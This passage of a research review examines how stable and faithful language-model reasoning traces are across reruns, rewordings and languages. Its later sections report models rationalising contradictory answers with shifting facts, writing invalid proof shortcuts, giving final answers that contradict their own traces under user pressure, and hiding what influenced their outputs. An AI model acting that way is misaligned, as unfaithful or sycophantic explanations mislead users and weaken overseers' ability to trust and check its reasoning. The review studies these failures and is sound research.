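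People also change their answers when they repeat a task. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, reanalysed data from 100 people who solved 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. Each syllogism had two premises, such as "All architects are bakers" and "All chemists are bakers", and people chose from nine responses, including that nothing follows. The researchers measured the distance between sets of responses, with zero meaning identical. The average distance was about 9.0 between the same person's two sets and about 11.5 between one person's first set and someone else's second. People's second answers were therefore closer to their own first answers than to other people's, but still differed considerably from them. Some of the change was improvement, which wouldn't happen with a model that starts each run afresh. The study compares people's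 responses and not their reasons, and its distances can't be converted into the percentages that Cochran reports.

### Written text

The text of a chain varies even more readily than its answer. Cochran had Qwen write chains for the same 500 problems at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.1. It finished both chains for 246 problems, and only 2.8% of these pairs had the same number of tokens, so the texts in the other pairs must have differed. The length of a chain still depended heavily on the problem, since 195 of the roughly 225 problems that exceeded the token limit at one temperature also exceeded it at the other.

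Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, compared what the text was about, but they used short written answers and not chains of thought. They gave the DeepSeek model a published paper about a simulation of shop staff, with 44 questions about the paper and how its authors had used data. They ran the same prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation. They then represented each answer as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compared the answers by cosine similarity:

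$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It averaged 0.664 over all questions and all 28 pairs of runs. Siebers and Frantz also compared answers from four different models, which gives a reference point.

| Type of question | Number of questions | DeepSeek, eight runs | Four different models |
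|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| Descriptive | 23 | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Evaluative | 5 | 0.586 | 0.459 |
| Explanatory | 13 | 0.551 | 0.474 |
| All, including two yes/no questions | 44 | 0.664 | 0.586 |

Overall, two runs of DeepSeek were only somewhat more alike than answers from two different models. The high factual figure comes from a single question, which asked for the paper's publication details. Answers varied most when the question asked why the researchers had done something. These answers explain other people's decisions, so they don't show how consistently a model explains its own answers, but they suggest that "why" questions leave more room for variation than "what" questions.

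The lowest-scoring question had an average similarity of only 0.355. Siebers and Frantz suggest that the model may be inconsistent where the paper is vague about its reasons.

Two answers can have a low similarity score without disagreeing. A person and DeepSeek both said that one question didn't apply, the person because the researchers had used the data where it existed, and DeepSeek because an earlier question didn't apply. Siebers and Frantz count these as the same content in different words. They describe cosine similarity as a coarse indicator of whether two texts cover the same topic. They don't say how they turned the answers into vectors, so it isn't clear how much the scores depend on shared words rather than shared meaning.

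### When two chains count as different

None of these studies compares reasoning step by step, so they show that answers and wording change between runs, but not how often the argument changes. Potatmitis and colleagues' software stores the responses from all their runs, so the data for such a comparison may already exist. Anyone who attempted the comparison would first have to decide when two chains count as the same.

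The simplest measure is word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The sentence "7 divides 91, so 91 is not prime" shares only one word out of 18 with the paraphrase "91 can be split into sevens, which means it has a factor", an overlap of 0.06. It shares six out of eight with the false statement "7 divides 93, so 93 is not prime", an overlap of 0.75. Word overlap can therefore be much lower for a paraphrase than for a false statement with similar wording.

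Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. A language model converts each text into a vector, with similar meanings tending to produce similar vectors, and researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors. But texts on the same topic also tend to score highly. Two different proofs that 91 isn't prime could get a high score, and a single wrong digit may hardly change it.

A third option is to split both chains into steps, decide which steps match, and divide the number of shared steps by the number of distinct steps in the two chains. Researchers have used step-level alignment scores, which are based on the same idea, to compare responses to reworded and translated questions. The table shows how each measure would usually treat some common differences between chains.

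| How the two chains differ | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps in different words | Different | Similar | Same |
| One wrong number | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Different at that step |
| Different proofs of the same answer | Partly different | Often similar | Mostly different |
| Same steps in another order | Same | Nearly the same | Same, unless order counts |

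Shared steps come closest to what most readers would mean by "the same argument", but the result depends on how the researcher splits the text. Cochran's prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split the chains at blank lines. In a sample of chains from Mistral, the median number of steps was 2 when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line break. For Qwen, the medians were 7 and 25. A step that covers half the solution will rarely match another in full, while a short one such as "7 × 13 = 91" will match easily. A person or another model also has to judge which steps are equivalent, and those judgements can vary.

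A reasoning graph built from many runs can show where the chains separate and where they meet. Suppose that in one run, the model rules out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors of 91, finds that 7 × 13 = 91, and concludes that 91 isn't prime. In another, it writes 91 as 100 − 9, factors this into (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), gets 7 × 13 = 91, and reaches the same conclusion. To build the graph, the researcher draws one point for each distinct step, so matching steps share a point. The researcher then draws an arrow from each step to the next and labels it with the number of runs that followed it.

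In this example, the graph has two separate beginnings that meet at 7 × 13 = 91 and then share an ending. The chains have two of their five distinct steps in common, a score of 0.4, but the graph also shows that all the variation comes before the factorisation. If 18 of 20 runs began with trial division, the graph would show that as well. (One of the strategies in *ReasonBENCH* is called Graph of Thoughts, but it has a different purpose. It lets a model combine and refine partial solutions while working on a problem.)

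Merging steps can also create paths that no run took. Suppose one run goes from step A to M to X, and another goes from B to M to Y. The graph then contains a path from A through M to Y, although the model never produced that argument. It might be very unlikely to produce it, because its next step depends on everything it has written, not only on M. Resampling from a point inside a single chain, as Macar and colleagues do, avoids this problem because every continuation starts from the same text.

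## Rewording or translating the question

Sun and colleagues compared chains of thought step by step, which the studies of repeated prompts didn't do. They reworded or translated each question, and in their main analysis they scored only pairs of responses with two correct answers, so any difference within a pair is between chains of thought that reached the same correct answer.

Earlier work on rewording mostly compared the answers. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, gave maths problems to 12 open models and varied the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the phrasing of the problem, or its language. They measured the share of a model's answers that matched its most common answer. This share was above 0.9 for every model when only the order of the examples changed. It was lower when the phrasing changed, and lowest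 when the language changed.

One problem used by Lai and colleagues asks how many hours a student spends in class over 16 weeks, with three one-hour classes on each of three days a week and two two-hour classes on each of two others. Qwen2.5-72B got the right total, 272, in nine of 11 languages. In German, it found 9 hours for the first set of days and 8 for the second, then added them. In Chinese, it found the hours for each kind of day, then calculated the weekly total in one line. Lai and colleagues say such paths "might be logically different", but many readers would call them the same method. They leave the consistency of reasoning paths to future work, which would need a rule for deciding such cases.

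### Scoring two traces

Sun and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three collections: MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice academic questions), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need general knowledge) and SciBench (college-level science problems). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, answered each question at temperature zero in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which makes 21 language pairs.

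Sun and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was valid, and dropped a question if any of that reasoning was judged invalid. Between 268 and 451 of the 500 questions remained, depending on the model and the collection.

The prompt told the models to start every step with an English label ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") even when they wrote the rest in another language. A program splits each trace at these labels, so it applies the same rule in every language. It stops at the line with the final answer, then splits each step into sentences.

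Next, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the program calculates the cosine similarity between sentences from the two traces. These raw values mean different things in different pairs of languages. For Claude Opus 4.6 on StrategyQA, unrelated sentences had an average similarity of 0.16 in one pair of languages and 0.38 in another. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each raw similarity $c$:

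$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the average similarity between sentences from different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of similarity between sentences and their machine translations. Results are clipped to the range 0 to 1. With a ceiling of 0.95, a raw similarity of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the floor is 0.16, but 0.39 if the floor is 0.38.

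The remaining stages are easier to follow with an example. Here are two invented answers to the question of whether 91 is prime:

| Step | English trace | Spanish trace, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 is odd, so 2 doesn't divide it. | The digits of 91 add up to 10, so 3 doesn't divide it. |
| 2 | Its digits add up to 10, so 3 doesn't divide it. | 91 ends in 1, so 2 doesn't divide it. |
| 3 | 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 isn't prime. | 91 = 100 − 9 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3). That is 7 × 13, so 91 isn't prime. |

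The program compares every English step with every Spanish step, one sentence at a time. Suppose step 3 has one sentence in English and two in Spanish, and the English sentence has a rescaled similarity of 0.3 to the first Spanish sentence and 0.9 to the second. The best match for the English sentence is 0.9. The best matches for the Spanish sentences are 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.6. The program then takes the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. This score drops if either step contains something the other lacks.

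Suppose the other comparisons come out as follows:

| | Spanish 1 | Spanish 2 | Spanish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| English 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| English 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Structural similarity, or $S$, repeats the procedure with whole steps. The best matches for the English steps are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.72, an average of 0.84. The Spanish steps have the same average. Calling the two averages $P$ and $R$,

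$$S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which here is also 0.84. One step can be the best match for several others, so $S$ tolerates some differences in how the models divide up their reasoning.

Every step has the same weight in $S$, however much it contributes to the argument. In this example, only the third step shows that 91 isn't prime. The Spanish trace finds the factors by a different method, yet this lowers $S$ only from 0.90 to 0.84.

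Order consistency measures whether matching steps come in the same order, on a scale from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order throughout. The three English steps form three pairs. Two pairs keep their order in the Spanish explanation, but steps 1 and 2 are reversed, so the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Sun and colleagues' version matches each step to several candidates, giving most of the weight to the closest ones, and produces a score of 0.35 for this example.

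The last measure, whole-answer similarity ($H$), ignores the steps. A second encoder, which can handle longer texts, turns each complete trace into a vector, and $H$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Sun and colleagues treat $H$ as the standard method that theirs should improve on.

They checked all three measures by comparing an English trace, about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, with a Chinese translation and with deliberately altered versions.

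| Chinese version | $S$ | Order | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Same steps in reverse | 0.86 | −0.96 | 0.83 |
| General claims instead of specific dates | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| An unrelated argument | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Reversing the steps hardly affects $H$, and replacing the dates with vaguer claims lowers it only a little. Even a direct translation gets an $S$ of 0.83, so a score well below 1 doesn't by itself mean the reasoning differs. The unrelated argument gets an order score of 0.50, which shows that the order score means little when few steps match.

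### Agreement across languages

Sun and colleagues report averages for each of the 18 combinations of model and collection. $S$ ranged from 0.502 to 0.629, order consistency from 0.307 to 0.470, and $H$ from 0.770 to 0.857.

The scales of $H$ and $S$ aren't comparable, so the apparently large gap between them is hard to interpret. An unrelated argument scores 0.35 on one and almost 0 on the other. The gap also depends on the encoder. For Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.21 with the original sentence encoder, and 0.23 and 0.13 with two others. For this reason, Sun and colleagues base their main claim on rankings within one model, collection and pair of languages.

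They took the quarter of trace pairs with the highest $H$ and measured what share of them fell outside the top quarter for $S$. This share would be 0% if the two measures ranked the pairs identically and about 75% if they were unrelated. It was between 52.1% and 67.3%, so $H$ carries some information about whether the steps match, but not much. Changing the sentence encoder for Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results, from 50.1% to 65.5%.

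Some of this mismatch may be noise, since random variation in either score would also change the rankings. Each model answered each question only once per language, so the study can't show how much is noise.

One StrategyQA question is whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow. The English and Spanish traces both answer no, with an $H$ of 0.875 but an $S$ of 0.338 and an order score of 0.009. Both give cold, slipping and frostbite as the main reasons, but their supporting points differ. The English trace discusses whether thick socks would help, and the Spanish one compares sandals with winter boots.

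A SciBench example is harder to interpret. It asks for the pressure of a gas before it was compressed at constant temperature. The Hindi and Russian traces both work out the original volume, apply Boyle's law, convert the units and round the result to 3.38 atmospheres. The Russian trace lists the data first and combines the law with the calculation, while the Hindi trace separates them. Their $S$ is only 0.269, lower than for the sandals example, although most readers would probably call this the same solution. A low $S$ can therefore reflect how a model groups and orders its steps, and perhaps how well the encoder handles formulas, as well as a real difference in reasoning.

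If packaging explained most of the mismatch between $H$ and $S$, the mismatch should shrink when both traces have the same number of steps. Sun and colleagues found that it stayed between 49.5% and 71.0% in such pairs. A difference in the number of steps therefore can't explain most of the mismatch, but packaging still might, since two traces with five steps each can divide the work differently.

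Agreement was lowest at the end of the trace. In pairs that included English, the last English step had an average best match of 0.504, compared with 0.546 for middle steps, although both traces were about to give the same answer. This drop is partly due to step length, because on two of the three collections the drop was largest when the last step was short.

### Two wordings in English

To separate the effect of language from ordinary variation, Sun and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reword about 100 questions from each collection in English, keeping the exact meaning but as little of the original wording as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the reworded questions. The researchers then compared each model's trace for the original English question with its trace for the reworded one and its traces in the other languages.

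The two English traces had a higher $S$ than the average cross-language pair for 272 of the 337 questions that passed the filters. The average difference was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.077 to 0.103. The rescaling favours the English pairs by at most 0.024, which is too little to explain the result.

Each row's absolute scores are averages over 41 to 68 questions. In each cell, the first number compares the two English traces and the second compares English with the other languages.

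| Collection and model | $S$ | Order | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.658 / 0.534 | 0.599 / 0.500 | 0.922 / 0.804 |
| MMLU-ProX, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.609 / 0.543 | 0.416 / 0.389 | 0.923 / 0.813 |
| SciBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.695 / 0.562 | 0.441 / 0.353 | 0.929 / 0.814 |
| SciBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.591 / 0.509 | 0.404 / 0.357 | 0.917 / 0.811 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.615 / 0.575 | 0.438 / 0.401 | 0.911 / 0.803 |
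| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 / 0.507 | 0.335 / 0.267 | 0.897 / 0.790 |

Changing the language clearly matters, but most of the divergence seems to occur even between two English traces. Averaged over the six rows, $S$ is about 0.63 for two English traces and 0.54 across languages. The direct translation in the Aristotle example scored 0.83, so two English traces fall 0.20 below that standard, and changing the language lowers the score by another 0.09. A single artificial example is a weak standard, however, and scores from different pairs of languages are only roughly comparable.

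The mismatch between $H$ and $S$ also appeared when both traces were in English. Between 41.2% and 60.0% of the English pairs in the top quarter for $H$ were outside the top quarter for $S$, compared with 50.5% to 64.6% of the cross-language pairs in the same experiment. High overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether the steps match, even within English.

The cause of differences between two English traces is less clear. Sun and colleagues used one paraphrase per question and never ran the same prompt twice, so the differences may come from the new wording or from the variation that would occur between two runs of one prompt. A study with several paraphrases of each question and several runs of each paraphrase could separate the two effects. It could also estimate the reliability of $S$ for individual questions, which isn't possible with a single paraphrase.

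### What readers notice

An automatic score is useful only if it reflects differences that people would recognise. Sun and colleagues asked bilingual volunteers to compare 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces from Claude Opus 4.6, all with correct answers. They rated each pair "same", "partially different" or "substantially different" without seeing the scores.

| Rank correlation with the ratings | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
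|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order consistency | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| $H$ | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The difference between the correlations for $S$ and $H$ was statistically significant for both pairs of languages (p = 0.007). The volunteers also marked how the traces differed. In the English–Spanish pairs, they marked missing content, steps of different sizes and a different order three to four times as often when $S$ was low as when it was high, but they marked differences in wording about equally often in both cases. In the English–Chinese pairs with a low $S$, they marked missing content most often and differences in wording least often.

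The ratings were noisy too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the volunteers was 0.41 for English–Chinese and 0.58 for English–Spanish. Correcting for this noise raises the correlations with $S$ to 0.47 and 0.49. So $S$ measures some of what readers judge, but leaves out much of it.

Both groups of volunteers also rated 12 English–English pairs, as a check that they used the scale in the same way. With "same" counting as 2 and "substantially different" as 0, these pairs averaged 1.36 in one group and 1.31 in the other, compared with 1.29 and 1.28 for the cross-language pairs. Twelve pairs are too few to measure the effect of language, but the volunteers evidently found many differences between English traces too.

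GPT-5.6 was a poor substitute for the volunteers. Given the same instructions, it labelled none of the 60 English–Chinese pairs "substantially different". In one pair that the volunteers had labelled substantially different, one trace eliminated every option in turn and the other went straight to the answer. GPT-5.6 labelled these traces the same.

### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Someone who sees a model justify one answer in two different ways may doubt the answer. Sun and colleagues tested whether this doubt is warranted, using English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, including 225 pairs in which both answers were wrong. A randomly chosen correct pair has a higher $S$ than a randomly chosen wrong pair about 65% of the time.

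But hard questions produce both more mistakes and more varied reasoning. Among correct pairs, $S$ averaged 0.526 when the model answered the question correctly in only two of the seven languages, and 0.579 when it did so in all seven. When Sun and colleagues compared wrong pairs with correct pairs of equal difficulty, the 65% fell to about 54%, which is within the range of chance. The adjustment may go too far, because a pair with two wrong answers itself makes its question look harder. Even so, a low $S$ seems to indicate a hard question more than a wrong answer.

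The score could still help people decide what to check first. Reviewing the quarter of pairs with the lowest $S$ would uncover 44.0% of the shared mistakes, compared with 28.9% for the lowest $H$ and 25% for a random quarter. But only about 2% of all pairs with matching answers contain a shared mistake, so a reviewer checking the lowest-$S$ quarter would find one in only three or four of every 100 pairs.

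A high $S$ also does not guarantee a correct answer. One StrategyQA question is whether the Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, and the answer in the key is yes. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages, with an average $S$ of 0.756. Each time, it took "European political agency" to mean a body of the EU or of Europe as a whole, and noted that the Office belonged to the British government.

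### Swapping traces between languages

Comparing two texts can't show whether their differences affect the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had models reason about primary-school maths problems in 11 languages, then inserted the trace from one language after the same question in another and asked for the answer.

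With a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, traces in Telugu reduced accuracy on Chinese questions to 40%, while traces in Chinese raised accuracy on Telugu questions to 87%. Some of these traces are wrong, unlike those in the pairs that Sun and colleagues scored, so much of the effect probably comes from mistakes in the Telugu reasoning.

The language of the question also affected accuracy when the trace stayed the same. Given the same Swahili traces, the model answered 26% of 250 questions correctly when they were in Swahili and 33% when they were in English, a difference of about 18 answers. The model must therefore have used something besides the text of the trace, such as its reading of the question. So two matching traces don't establish that a model reached its answers in the same way.

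### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can look very consistent when only their verdicts are compared. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, including ten that appeared in two wordings. Each model answered each scenario three times with its thinking mode off, or at its lowest setting, and three times with it on. For every model in both modes, the majority verdict was the same for both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs.

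With so few pairs, the true rates are uncertain. A model that kept its verdict in only 70% of all possible pairs would still have about a 3% chance of scoring ten out of ten. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence about the reasons, because many different arguments can support the same yes/no verdict. Suppose a model picks one of 20 arguments at random each time, and 19 of them support "permissible". Two verdicts would agree about 90% of the time, but two arguments would match only 5% of the time. This happens in Sun and colleagues' main results, where the answers in every scored pair agree but the steps often don't.

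The layout of Madur's prompt is another reason to treat verdicts and explanations separately. The model has to give its verdict first, then a confidence rating, the name of an ethical framework such as utilitarianism, and two or three sentences of reasoning. When a model answers without thinking first, these sentences can't have influenced the verdict, because the model writes them afterward.

Madur recorded how often the framework changed between samples of the same prompt and when thinking mode was turned on, but didn't compare the reasons given for the two wordings. Across the three samples, each model's verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its framework on 4 to 22. Turning on thinking mode changed 1% to 9% of verdicts and 9% to 19% of frameworks. The frameworks are only labels that the models chose for themselves, and there were six frameworks to choose from but only two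 verdicts, so some extra variation is expected.

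## Explanations that are stable but do not account for the answer

Sun et al. and Madur mostly compared responses in which the answer stayed the same and the reasons varied. Models also sometimes change their answer while hardly changing their reasons. A model can also repeat a flawed justification so consistently that rerunning the prompt only makes the justification look more trustworthy. Both kinds of explanation are stable but leave out something that decided the answer.

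### Yes to both questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of yes/no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared. One question might ask whether the first of two books is longer than the second, and the other whether the second is longer than the first, so the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. The 4,834 pairs cover 29 kinds of fact, such as page counts, release dates and latitudes. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, reasoning step by step before each answer.

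One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. Many of those 126 traces contain the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. That argument would justify answering no to both questions, but the model didn't use it for the first one.

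In other pairs the facts change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on, answered in 25 of 25 runs that the film *Taal* came out later than the film *Puratchikkaaran*. It also answered in 23 of 25 runs that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999 to match its answer. When the researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave years from 1987 to 2013. Some uncertainty appeared in 32% of its thinking traces, but never in the final response.

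Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- At least 15 of the 20 responses to the pair give the same answer.
- The model leans towards yes or no by at least five percentage points over all questions of that type, such as those about which book is shorter.
- The answer that the model favours in the pair matches this lean.

Coin tosses would meet the first condition in about 4% of pairs. They would hardly ever meet the second, because a typical group has more than 1,600 responses.

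GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, and the rate barely depended on temperature. It was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0. Much the same types of question produced these pairs at each temperature, with correlations of 0.966 to 0.992 between temperatures. By the usual standards of test-retest reliability, this is an excellent measure of the model's tendency to contradict itself.

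Individual pairs are less stable than the totals. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question in the unfaithful pairs. On average across these models, 76% of the pairs still met the conditions. Counting every pair equally lowers the figure to about 70%, because two models kept all their pairs but had only two and seven pairs. Some loss is normal when researchers select extreme cases from a few noisy responses and then measure them again.

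Ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed their filter and judged 2% ambiguous. Ambiguity at that level can't explain a rate of 13%, but it could explain much of the rate for models such as DeepSeek R1 (0.37%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.14%). All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

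The wording of a question may also affect which facts the model recalls. If Claude recalls 1990 for one question and 2013 for the other, its comparison with 1999 may describe exactly how it got each answer. The trace would then leave out only why the date changed. Different recall can't explain pairs where only the argument changed, but a classifier found that these made up a median of just 18% of unfaithful pairs. In 52%, only the facts changed.

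Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B before it began to reason. The best probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question, including types not in the probe's training data. This suggests that the model's lean toward yes or no exists before the reasoning starts. But the researchers chose this probe from those trained at many layers and positions, and they didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

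The researchers found a different repeated flaw in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* above 1. The final answer is correct, but the argument doesn't support it, and the model called the step invalid when asked about it in a new conversation. About 19% of this model's correct solutions contained such a shortcut. When the researchers reran problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one too.

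### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compares traces in which a model reversed its answer. The study used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. Eight models, two of them thinking versions of others in the group, answered under these conditions:

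| Condition | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Reconsider its earlier answer after a user presents the document |
| Document only | Answer from the document alone |
| Own knowledge | Answer from what it knows, with the document shown and a warning that it may contain errors |

A flip pair is two responses by one model to the same obscure question, one under the conflict condition and one under the own-knowledge condition, where the model follows the document in one response and rejects it in the other. There were 71 such pairs, about a fifth of all comparisons.

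The study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the traces, then measured the embedding similarity between pairs of traces. Similarity averaged 0.784 for pairs where the answer flipped and 0.817 for pairs where it stayed the same, a ratio of 96%. Traces for unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

Only GPT-4o showed a reliable difference in similarity between its flip pairs and its other pairs. Its flip pairs were less similar by 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.188). In the flip pairs that the study's author read, GPT-4o gave specific facts under the conflict condition, such as a birthplace in Norway, but said it didn't know under the other condition. The other models had between 3 and 13 flip pairs each, too few to rule out a difference.

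The 96% would be strong evidence if embedding similarity could detect the part of a trace that decides the answer. But such scores can miss important changes, as with the altered traces about Aristotle. The encoder used here averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, as *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) describes. The traces in flip pairs had about 185 tokens on average. Suppose two of them are identical except for one 15-token sentence, which makes up about 8% of each. Treat the shared text and the two different sentences as three unrelated directions of equal length. The cosine similarity is then

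$$\frac{0.92^2}{0.92^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.99$$

Even a completely different deciding sentence would barely lower the score. The calculation leaves out the effect of surrounding words on each token's vector, but tests on real sentences give similar results. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants produced a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

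The study repeated its comparison with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the words they share in the same order. The results were similar, but adding a single "not" would hardly change this score either.

Such measures can miss the sentences that account, at least on the surface, for two different answers. The traces about the Japanese astronomer have a similarity of 0.916, but the one that follows the document includes the possibility that there may be a politician with the same name. The one that rejects the document includes a statement that the description doesn't fit the model's knowledge.

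Removing the attribution phrases makes the problem worse. The conditions differ mainly in which source the model has been told to trust, so a faithful explanation would probably mention the source, most obviously with a phrase like "the document says" or "based on my knowledge." The study removed these phrases so that stock wording wouldn't exaggerate the differences, but this may also have removed part of the explanation. The 96% therefore shows that models repeat most of their background facts when they change their answer, but not that their argument stayed the same. To find that out, someone would have to read each trace without the answer and decide which answer it supports.

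### When the trace holds and the answer changes

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, did much the same thing with a language model as the reader. They asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times in the same conversation. The challenges came in random order and contained no new evidence. Some expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some claimed that most people disagreed, and others suggested a particular wrong answer.

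In each round, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right. A judge then read the trace and named the option that it concluded, or reported that it reached no clear conclusion. The judge knew which letters were possible but saw neither the question nor the correct answer, so it couldn't simply solve the problem itself. These two results give four combinations:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
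|---|---|---|
| **Trace concludes the right answer** | Both right | Unfaithful capitulation |
| **Trace concludes a wrong answer** | Right answer despite the trace | Both wrong |

In one case of unfaithful capitulation, the question is where tonsil tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", the trace goes through the options again and ends at C, the correct answer, but the final response to the user gives D.

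For their main result, Li and colleagues examined the first round with a wrong answer for every question that the model had initially got right and later got wrong. The trace still supported the correct answer in 50.7% of 67 cases on a set of general-knowledge questions and in 50.0% of 40 cases on a harder academic set. With reasoning switched off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first two figures are 39% to 62% and 35% to 65%.

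They conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer. But reasoning also made the model much less likely to change its answer, which affects the percentages. If the reported rates of answer changes cover the same cases, multiplying them gives roughly the following for every 100 questions answered correctly at first.

| Questions | Reasoning | Answer changes | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
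|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| General knowledge | Off | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Academic | On | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Academic | Off | 37 | 5 | 32 |

Reasoning adds only two to four cases of unfaithful capitulation per 100 questions. Most of the rise from about 13% to 50% comes from the drop in the other kind of change. The comparison is also uneven. With reasoning off, a model writes no separate trace, so the judge presumably read the reply itself, which is more likely to agree with its own answer.

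A second judge, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with the first. It read 100 traces from cases of unfaithful capitulation and named the same option as the first judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one. But both judges saw traces cut to 6,000 characters, so if the cut removed the end of a long trace, neither could have detected a late change in the conclusion.

A separate check makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Li and colleagues looked at the model's token probabilities just after the trace, where the answer letter would come. The correct letter was the most likely one in 84% of 80 cases of unfaithful capitulation, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all 80. They propose that the user's wrong suggestion interferes while the model writes its reply. The wrong answers could also be accidents of sampling, since a model that gives the correct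 letter a probability of 0.82 will still pick another letter 18% of the time. The researchers selected these cases because the answer was wrong, so such accidents would be overrepresented. Generating the reply many times from the same trace would show how many were accidents.

A trace can also be wrong when the answer is right. Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, this changed 13% of the answers it was applied to from wrong to right and 56% from right to wrong. So in many of these disagreements, the original answer was apparently right and the trace, as the judge read it, was wrong.

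Even so, a model usually relies on its trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that replacing the correct answer in a trace with a wrong one made between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on model size, even though the evidence for the right answer was still in the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text inserted into the reasoning could make models drop items they otherwise included in over 99% of responses. However, a reader can't tell from the trace alone when a model hasn't relied on it.

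### Sensitivity as well as stability

These experiments all suggest that an explanation should stay the same while the causes of the answer stay the same, and change when those causes change. Rerunning a prompt can check the first property, stability, but checking the second, sensitivity, requires changing something that affects the answer.

Suppose Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat come from a bias towards "no". Reversing the question changes the justification but not this cause. In the conversations with Qwen, the user's challenge introduces a new cause, but the trace stays the same. An explanation can fail either half of the test even if every statement in it is true.

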